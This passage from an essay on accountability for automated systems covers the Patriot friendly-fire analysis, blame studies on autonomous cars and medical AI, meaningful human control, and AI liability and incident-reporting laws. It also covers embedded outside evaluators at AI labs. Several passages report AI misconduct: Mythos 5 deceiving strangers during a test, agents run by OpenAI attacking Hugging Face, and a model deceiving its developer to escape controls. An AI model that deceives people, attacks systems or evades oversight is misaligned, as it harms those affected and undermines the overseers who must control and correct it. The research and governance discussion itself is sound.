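| 4. List the immediate events | From the IFF check on the ground to the missile strike |
| 5. Analyse the physical system | Silent transponder, no cockpit warning, broad missile criteria, no data link |
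| 6. Ask why each higher level allowed the flaws below it | Seven levels, including the two crews |
| 7. Examine communication and coordination | IFF codes, airspace and the shared air picture |
| 8. Look for drift towards higher risk | The decision to let the battery operate without its data link |
| 9. Recommend changes | Nine changes, to both British and American practice |

McCarthy had no new evidence and worked mainly from the published British summary and the Defense Science Board's report, but he raised points that the board's summary does not. The board had said that the missile criteria were too broad. McCarthy argued that the battalion headquarters could have narrowed them, even without a data link, by passing tighter criteria by voice through the neighbouring battery for the crew to type in.

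McCarthy also gave more weight to the transponder's failure to reply, which may have lasted for the whole mission. He noted that controllers commonly challenge aircraft entering controlled airspace, so he wanted to know why nobody had reported the missing replies before the jet tried to land. He also pointed out that if the technicians who load the codes test the transponder on the ground against those same codes, they can confirm that it works but not that the codes are right.

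McCarthy found that the land and air headquarters, higher in the chain of command, both had liaison officers, yet the approach to Ali Al Salem still took no account of the Patriot batteries. The board had mentioned a breakdown in planning and communication, but McCarthy attributed it to particular commands.

The thesis has gaps that a fuller inquiry could have closed. A CAST analysis should explain the reasons behind each decision, but McCarthy often had to guess, writing for example that the battalion may have believed IFF would be enough. He set a constraint that operators must be able to end an engagement after launch, but never examined whether this crew could have done so. His map of the organisation stops at the wartime headquarters and leaves out the engineers, testers and trainers who, according to John Hawley, had known for years that Patriot misclassified tracks. Analysts using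 Leveson's method are supposed to cover the whole structure, so this omission is a limit of McCarthy's application, though it also shows that an analyst still has to choose where to stop.

A more basic objection is that an account naming every level may hold nobody answerable. Elish draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that the responsibility of key individuals is obscured. McCarthy unintentionally gives an example when he faults the battery's procedures, the battalion and the joint headquarters for the same broad missile criteria without saying which of them had to act.

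Leveson would reply that this is deliberate. She holds that "blame is the enemy of safety" because a search for culprits ends the inquiry too soon. The British board had a similar rule, which probably helped it get statements from American soldiers, whom it could not punish.

But CAST can make people more answerable than McCarthy's version of it does. In CAST's sixth step, the investigator checks whether anyone had the job of enforcing each constraint. If nobody did, the fault lies with whoever assigned the jobs. If several levels did, the investigator can look for the lowest one that had both the authority to act and enough information to know it should. For the missile criteria, that was probably the battalion, which commanded the battery and could still reach it by radio. But the battalion may not have known how often friendly jets matched the criteria. If the Army's testers knew and hadn't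 passed it on, the investigator would then consider whether they were responsible.

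## Whom people blame when a human and a machine share control

Leveson wants investigators to look beyond the operator, but investigators, like jurors and journalists, may already be inclined to blame a person more than a machine. Researchers have tested for this inclination by asking participants to read vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented accidents, and then rate the blame.

### When both drivers make a mistake

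Awad and seven colleagues (2020) ran five such studies between 2016 and 2019. In the main vignettes, a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. The primary driver drove the car, and the secondary driver watched and could override. The car resembled a Tesla on Autopilot when the primary driver was a machine, and Toyota's Guardian, which can take control from a person in an emergency, when the primary driver was human.

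In some vignettes, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the secondary driver, and whether it was the human or the machine made no reliable difference. In other vignettes, the primary driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver did not intervene, so both had erred. For these cases, participants in all five studies rated the human as more to blame than the machine on a scale from 0 to 100.

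| Study | Participants | Material | Extra blame on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, recruited online | Short text | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382, recruited online | Short text | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389, recruited online | A choice between killing one person and five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375, recruited online | Mock news article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Mock news article | 2.6 points |

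The last result is the most relevant to juries, and the gap it found is small. The machine scored about 66 and the human about 69, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.9 to 4.3 points. Study 4 used the same design, so its larger gap is probably due largely to the kind of people who sign up for online tasks.

The gap arose mainly because people blamed the machine less when a human was involved. In the first study, a machine acting as primary driver scored 68 with another machine as backup and 57 with a human as backup, although the car behaved identically. According to the preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a low opinion of human drivers does not explain the difference.

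Awad and colleagues expected the public to under-react to faults in shared-control cars. In the first fatal Tesla and Uber crashes, both the human and the machine failed. If people mostly blame the human for such crashes, there will be little public pressure for regulation, and juries will tend to absolve manufacturers, which will then have less reason to improve their designs. The researchers saw a precedent in the years before the 1960s, when carmakers largely escaped liability for occupants' injuries because people attributed crashes to driver error. Regulation then forced carmakers to design cars that protected people in a crash. The researchers therefore suggested that federal law, rather than juries, might have to set the standard for shared-control cars.

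A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for that forecast. The Miami jury in the Benavides case assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla, but it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

### Studies that found more blame for the machine

Researchers led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University found what looks like the opposite in experiments on partly automated cars, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*. Participants blamed the automation and its maker for a crash the automation caused more than they blamed a human driver for a crash the driver caused. They also judged crashes caused by automation more severe and thought the victims deserved more compensation. Liu's team calls this "blame attribution asymmetry" and suggests that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings. The team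 warned policymakers about over-reaction, whereas Awad's team had warned about under-reaction.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found a similar asymmetry when it compared a human driving alone with a machine driving alone. Participants blamed the machine more for the same mistake, but the difficulty of the situation affected blame far more. In the second of the paper's two studies, with 317 participants, average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. A rough calculation from the paper's test statistics suggests that difficulty explained over a quarter of the variation in blame, and the type of driver about 2%.

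People's bias can be against either the machine or the human, depending on the accident. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University showed people six accidents, each in two versions that differed only in whether a human or an automated vehicle was driving. People blamed the automated vehicle more in five of the accidents and the human much more in the sixth. Their paper, *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, attributes such judgments to beliefs about what automated vehicles can do.

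### Whether the driver could have intervened

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested with 250 participants whether people blame drivers less when the drivers can do little to avoid a crash. In every vignette, the car had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and told the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the vignette, the driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming.

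Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, and they recognized that lower awareness made it harder to take over. Yet they held the distracted driver about 10 points more responsible than the attentive one. They held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and its manufacturer about 56 points less.

The researchers found no reliable difference in blame between drivers who chose a distraction and those whose minds wandered. If people judged the Tempe operator the same way, they might have blamed her as much for daydreaming as for streaming a show. But with only 50 people per vignette, the study could have missed a difference of several points.

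People do seem to respond to larger differences in control. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service personnel, cites research in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. Beckers and colleagues cite studies in which people shifted responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver could not override the car. People may therefore give more weight to whether the driver had a steering wheel than to whether the driver had a real chance of using it in time, which is how a moral crumple zone would form.

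### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Doctors who use AI, like a ship's crew or a missile crew, must decide whether to accept what a machine reports. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

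| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants knew how often its all-clear results were wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A correct AI hurt the radiologist's case with jurors much more than an incorrect AI helped it. Jurors who reasoned the same way would blame the Vincennes crew, whose equipment was right, more than the Patriot crew.

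The same group found that a doctor's procedure affects blame. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. The extra reading did not change the patient's outcome, but it showed that the doctor had formed an independent opinion.

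Researcher Grayson Baird worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". If he is right, fear of blame could itself cause automation bias.

That risk seems to depend on what the AI recommends. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient was then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the new study also included 248 German physicians. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

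| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated rejecting standard advice from the AI as less reasonable than accepting it, by a third to a half of a standard deviation. When the advice was unusual, they rated accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they also judged a doctor more harshly for overriding the AI and departing from normal practice.

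### Soldiers and AI agents

People assign blame differently in military cases. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it. They blamed an autonomous drone or an AI about as much for cancelling as for launching. A rule requiring crews to hold fire longer might therefore expose them to more blame when waiting leads to harm.

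*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no difference in how people blamed humans and machines. In three studies with 628 participants, a human and a machine each acted independently in driving, medical and military settings. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who made the harmful choice. Their vignettes involved someone who wanted money and someone who hacked bank accounts to get it.

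| Who decided what | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human told the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Human asked for money; AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI told a human to hack | 87 | 57 |
| AI asked for money; human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose to hack. They held humans to a stricter standard than AIs for the same conduct, although they often blamed the AI more within a single story. Blame scores for choosing to hack were 94 for a human and 74 for an AI. For carrying out an order to hack, they were 87 and 47. The Mythos 5 incident falls between the first two rows because the institute had asked for hacking but not for an attack on a stranger.

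### Where the blame goes when nobody can sue the machine

A jury cannot assign a share of the fault to a car or an AI model, because neither is a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, its user and the system itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks in both cases they judged, 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again, to see where the machine's share would go.

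One participant, for example, assigned 15% of the blame to the AI. If the company is responsible for its AI, the company should take over that 15%. If the AI drops out, each remaining share should grow by a factor of 100/(100 − 15).

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| All shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
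| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Here the company's share of the blame fell after its AI was removed from the list. Where a court deducts the victim's share from the damages, the increase in that share from 10% to 25% would reduce the award for a $100,000 injury by $15,000.

When people answered again with the AI off the list, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company in 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed it. The figure was 27% when measured against proportional growth in the remaining parties' shares. Some of this movement may be noise, because no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

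### What could reconcile the results

Differences in what the teams compared explain much of the conflict. Liu's team and Franklin's compared a crash caused by a machine with one caused by a person. Awad's team compared a human and a machine that had both failed while driving the same car. People can judge a machine harshly when it fails alone and still excuse it when a human could have caught the mistake.

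High expectations of machines do not fully explain why people blame them. Michael Bernstein, who led the radiology studies, thinks people assume AI "gets everything perfect", and the effect of publishing its error rate supports him. But Franklin and colleagues found that participants blamed a machine more than a human for the mistakes in the study's stories, even though they thought the machine was slightly more likely to make them. People may therefore hold machines to a standard they do not expect them to meet.

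How people assign blame also depends on whom they can choose from. Participants in the radiology experiments were asked only about the radiologist, so they could not blame the software's maker. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants blamed the user less, even though the user in that version had also left the AI unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse. Judgments of the AI hardly changed.

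Wording alone can greatly change how much people blame the user. In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user fell from 50 to 28, though the user's actions were the same. The two figures come from separately recruited groups, so the description may not account for the whole drop. Still, an accident report that refers only to "the system" could make the operator seem more to blame than a report that names the system's parts.

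### From a vignette to an investigation

Awad's participants knew from the vignettes that both the human and the machine driver had erred. Investigators spend months trying to establish such facts. In the Uber case, the NTSB had to work out what the car had detected, when an attentive operator could have seen Elaine Herzberg, and who had switched off Volvo's automatic braking. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars, and none of Awad's vignettes included a manager who had made such a decision.

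Readers of vignettes also judge alone and have nothing at stake. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that real reports contain upsetting details and that people hear others' opinions. Franklin and colleagues expect press coverage and social influence to magnify small biases. This is plausible for public opinion, but in a trial, expert witnesses and jury instructions could reduce those biases. The radiology experiment on double reading cannot predict the outcome of real cases (AJMC, 2026).

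The experiments are a better guide to whom people blame in the first days after an accident than to the conclusions of a report that comes out 20 months later. In Tempe, the police chief was speculating about who was at fault within days. In the radiology study, telling jurors the AI's error rate cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. That drop is about as large as the biggest gap Awad's team found between human and machine, and a full investigation adds hundreds of facts. Some may count against the operator, as a streaming service's records did in Tempe.

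Investigators may share this tendency despite their expertise, since the German physicians' judgments closely followed the public's. To test this directly, researchers could give accident investigators a full case file and vary only whether a person or a machine had missed the hazard.

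## Accountability rules for advanced AI

An accountability rule for an automated system can fail in two ways. It can hold a person responsible for something they barely controlled, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. It can also leave nobody responsible for a harm, because the operator, the employer and the developer can each truthfully say that they did not control the machine's behaviour. If a legislature protects operators and does nothing else, it solves the first problem but creates the second.

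### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the second problem in 2004. People had traditionally held a machine's operator responsible for what it did and its manufacturer responsible for its faults. Matthias argued that neither approach suits a machine that learns, because its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned since leaving the factory. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his definition of the resulting gap, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

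In 2007 Robert Sparrow considered an autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He argued that the programmers cannot foresee the choices of a system built to make its own, that the commander who sent the weapon does not pick its targets, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Because he held that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

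His argument is weakest on the commander. Someone who releases a weapon knowing that he cannot predict its targets has taken a risk, and the law punishes reckless risks. But the commander would answer for recklessness and not for the war crime, so part of the gap in responsibility remains. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof would fill it with what she calls "war torts", which make the state responsible because no individual acted with the necessary intent, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026).

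Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises. In a culpability gap, there is nobody to blame. In moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody was in a position to prevent it.

One of these gaps can exist without the others. No individual took the blame for the loss of the Tornado, but the British board publicly explained how it happened. In the F/A-18 case, US Central Command did not publicly name a culprit or give a full explanation. A no-fault investigation can close the accountability gaps without deciding who is guilty.

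### Meaningful human control

In debates over autonomous weapons, diplomats and campaigners called for "meaningful human control", a stricter requirement than having a person somewhere in the process. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase its standard definition in 2018. They adapted a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, under which people are responsible for acts that come from their own capacity to respond to reasons.

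The definition has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the facts and human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Tracing means that at least one person who designed or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

The Patriot missile system failed both conditions in 2003 even though soldiers were at the controls, and adding another soldier to press a button would not have fixed either failure. It failed the tracking condition because its criteria for identifying missiles did not fit the war in Iraq. It failed the tracing condition because the people who knew about its errors did not command the battery, and the crew who fired did not know about them.

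A system can also pass without a person approving each action. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives the example of a drone swarm whose human supervisors control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the morally significant classifications, but not every movement.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* contrasts two views of human control over weapons. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes require deliberate judgment over each engagement, while Merel Ekelhof finds that militaries spread control over a whole targeting cycle. A commander who sets good limits in the morning and then leaves the weapon alone has given up control under the first view, but under the second he may have exercised most of the control that anyone has.

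Critics have also asked whose reasons a system should track. An AI agent can follow its user's latest instruction and still defeat the purpose behind it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this good "proximal" tracking with failed "distal" tracking. The same paper discusses an argument that the reasons must be ones people ought to act on, not just ones they do act on. Otherwise, a fraudster's obedient agent would count as under meaningful human control.

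Speed is a practical difficulty. *Meaningful human command* (2023) questions whether people can control very fast actions as they happen. It proposes that commanders write their instructions before deployment, as patients do for medical care they may later be unable to discuss. This gives commanders time to think, but they must anticipate what will happen. The standby order to the Patriot batteries was an instruction of this kind, and it did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18.

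Tracing is difficult when many people and subsystems contribute to one outcome, as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) acknowledges. A company can also appear to satisfy the tracing condition by appointing someone to be responsible. If that person has a title but no real grasp of the system, they are a moral crumple zone. Theorists also haven't settled how much tracking is enough. *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that even authors who agree on the need for human control often disagree about what makes it meaningful.

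*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* favors the term "control gap". On this view, the main task is to build systems whose risks are morally acceptable, and assigning blame is secondary. That priority is sensible for engineers, but it does not identify anyone an injured person could sue.

### Rules that settle responsibility in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 most clearly divides responsibility between a self-driving car's user and the company behind it. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. Each authorised model has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives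 itself, such as speeding or running a red light. The user must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy.

If the car needs the person to drive, it must issue a "transition demand" that they can notice and give them enough time to respond. The immunity ends when that time runs out. The Act also makes it an offence for the company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

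This scheme deals with the moral crumple zone by removing the need for a human to supervise the car, but it does nothing for people who still have to supervise one. A Tesla owner using Autopilot must watch the road, so the car is not self-driving under the Act and the owner remains its driver. A safety driver in Rafaela Vasquez's position would have no immunity either. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

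Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. The Act does not set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of decisions per overseer.

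Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the national authorities, normally within 15 days and within ten if someone has died. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Because the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, it will have little practical effect before then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

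Compensation in Europe will depend more on the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

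Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, an operator's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured bystander, although the manufacturer may seek a contribution from the operator afterwards. Tesla would have owed the Miami claimants the full $129 million in compensation under this rule, instead of 33% of it. But the directive protects only individuals, not companies, and it does not cover purely financial losses, which are among the most likely results of an AI agent's mistake.

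The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Whoever authorises, directs or operates a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. For designers, the directive requires realistic tests, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear feedback on what the system is doing. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some defences against attacks too fast for people to handle one at a time, the kind Patriot's automatic mode is meant for.

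California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law gives little help to overseers or victims, and it defines incidents narrowly. The definition includes a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, for example, but it probably would not have covered Mythos 5's deception of strangers during the UK institute's test, which injured nobody.

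SB 53 may also be short-lived. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years.

| Rule | Who answers | For what | What the overseer is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The authorised company; the user after a handover period | How the car drives; taking over when asked | Notice, time and the controls |
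| EU AI Act | The developer and the organisation using the system | Design for oversight; choice of overseers; incident reports | Information, training and authority, but no set time |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | Injury and some other damage from a defect | Nothing specific |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders, operators and approving officials | Careful, lawful use; design and testing | Training, clear controls and feedback, but no set time |
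| California SB 53 | The developer | Published safety plans; incident reports | Nothing specific |

Only the British law guarantees all three things an overseer needs, but it guarantees them to someone who doesn't have to oversee the car until the car prompts them to.

### Whether protected operators stop paying attention

One objection to shielding operators is that they will take less care. More safety drivers may stream television shows at work if they cannot go to prison for it. Employers might also use this protection as an excuse to hire less careful people.

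This objection is strong for choices, such as starting a show, but weak for lapses of attention, because fear of punishment does little to prevent them. Even for choices, the evidence from Tempe is discouraging, since Uber's earlier firings did not keep Vasquez watching the road. Her case cannot show how many colleagues the firings deterred, but it suggests that a company relying on fear of punishment also needs to check its camera footage.

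People's duties should match what they can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists four things an employer can check before anything goes wrong: whether the responsible person has the authority to halt the action, access to the relevant information, tools to change the outcome, and time to intervene. If any of these is missing, "responsibility has followed proximity rather than control". The employer can then move the responsibility to whoever has the controls, or give the controls to the person who is already responsible.

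By this standard, Vasquez still has a real duty, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have a much smaller one because it lacked information. Matching duties to ability also puts pressure on people who tend to be left alone when the operator is prosecuted, such as whoever at Uber removed the second operator.

The British immunity works in much the same way. It protects the user while the car is driving itself and ends once the user has had fair warning. Deciding how much warning is fair will be hard, since a person absorbed in a film will need longer than one looking out of the window.

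### What an investigation of an AI failure needs

Accountability rules are of little use if nobody can establish what happened. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents involving self-driving cars. They will have powers to obtain evidence but will not assign blame or liability. There are no equivalent inspectors for incidents involving AI agents.

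*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a US proposal for a board to review cyber and AI failures, alongside safeguards for AI agents used by the federal government. The last similar American body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was set up after a 2021 executive order and had no power to compel evidence. Some of its members came from technology companies whose rivals or customers the board might have to investigate. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members. A new board would need powers and a term of office that do not depend on the administration's favour.

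After agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, METR set out the access outside investigators should have. The Decoder reports that they would need to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, and interview staff. They would try to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's proposed fix would reliably address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower one that would allow basic facts to be released earlier.

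Investigators may need an earlier version of a model than the one a company sells. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at successive stages of training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining only the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A company that deletes its intermediate checkpoints destroys the best evidence of when a tendency appeared.

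The AI Act preserves some of the evidence that investigators need. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and developers and users must normally keep the logs for at least six months. A developer investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. But the logging rules don't require anyone to keep the model itself, and the six-month minimum is shorter than the 20 months the NTSB took to investigate the Tempe crash. If the UK institute and Anthropic had kept only logs of the July incident, they could have read what Mythos 5 did but could not have replayed the incident with the facts changed.

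Witnesses have to be able to speak freely as well. US law keeps the NTSB's report out of civil damages cases partly for this reason. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities. Such protection has a drawback, because a victim may need the same facts in court. The European directive offers one way around this by letting the judge order disclosure directly from the company, so nobody has to use the safety investigator's interviews.

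Publishing the evidence behind a conclusion matters more in AI than in aviation because AI evaluation methods are newer. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Other engineers know how to judge the tests behind an aircraft investigator's conclusion, but an AI evaluator may have used a method invented that month, so a reader who sees only the conclusion has to trust the evaluator's judgment.

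### Access on the company's terms

Without a public investigator, outsiders depend on agreements with the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

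The first result came three weeks later, from METR's examination of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

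A House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable when a report is published online, but less persuasive when a parliamentary committee asks, because legislatures can read confidential papers in private.

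The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. METR's embedded team saw far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. An evaluator with deep access may publish a smaller share of what it knows and still tell the public more.

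OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The terms vary by assessor. Apollo Research set out its plan in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Apollo's publishing rules in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

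| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them |
| Other limits | None on broad conclusions in the first report | Remarks by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
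| What the evaluator can reveal | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access it asked for and did not get |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", the term OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used in a September promise. The ban on results about internal models is a serious restriction, since the Hugging Face incident happened during development.

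Witnesses have the least protection under these terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches the team and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Such an employee therefore cannot raise a concern with the team in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

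*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is normal practice for security flaws that an attacker could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding about how a past incident happened.

The NTSB also relies on manufacturers, but it decides who takes part and can expel a company, as it did with Tesla. OpenAI, by contrast, approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they get more access. A company can reasonably shape agreements like these, which are meant to assess risk, while everyone is still learning. But an inquiry into a death would need the power to overrule the company.

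### One approval among hundreds

A hypothetical case shows how the rules would work together. A hospital in the EU uses an AI agent to maintain its software, and one administrator must approve each change. The agent proposes 400 changes a day. The administrator approves one that looks routine, but it stops urgent test results from reaching doctors, and a patient suffers serious harm.

An administrator who has to approve 400 of an agent's changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If recognising a dangerous change takes ten minutes of study, reviewing them all properly would take 67 hours of work a day and need more than eight people. She could study only 48 changes a day by herself, so if she picked them at random she would catch at most 12% of the dangerous ones. If one change in 20,000 is dangerous and she approves everything unread, she would be wrong about once in 50 working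 days, and would learn from experience to trust the agent.

| Standard | Administrator | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| British car law, by analogy | Fully responsible, because she is monitoring | Little | Little |
| EU AI Act, if the agent is high-risk | Should have had support and authority | Must choose and equip her properly | Must design for effective oversight |
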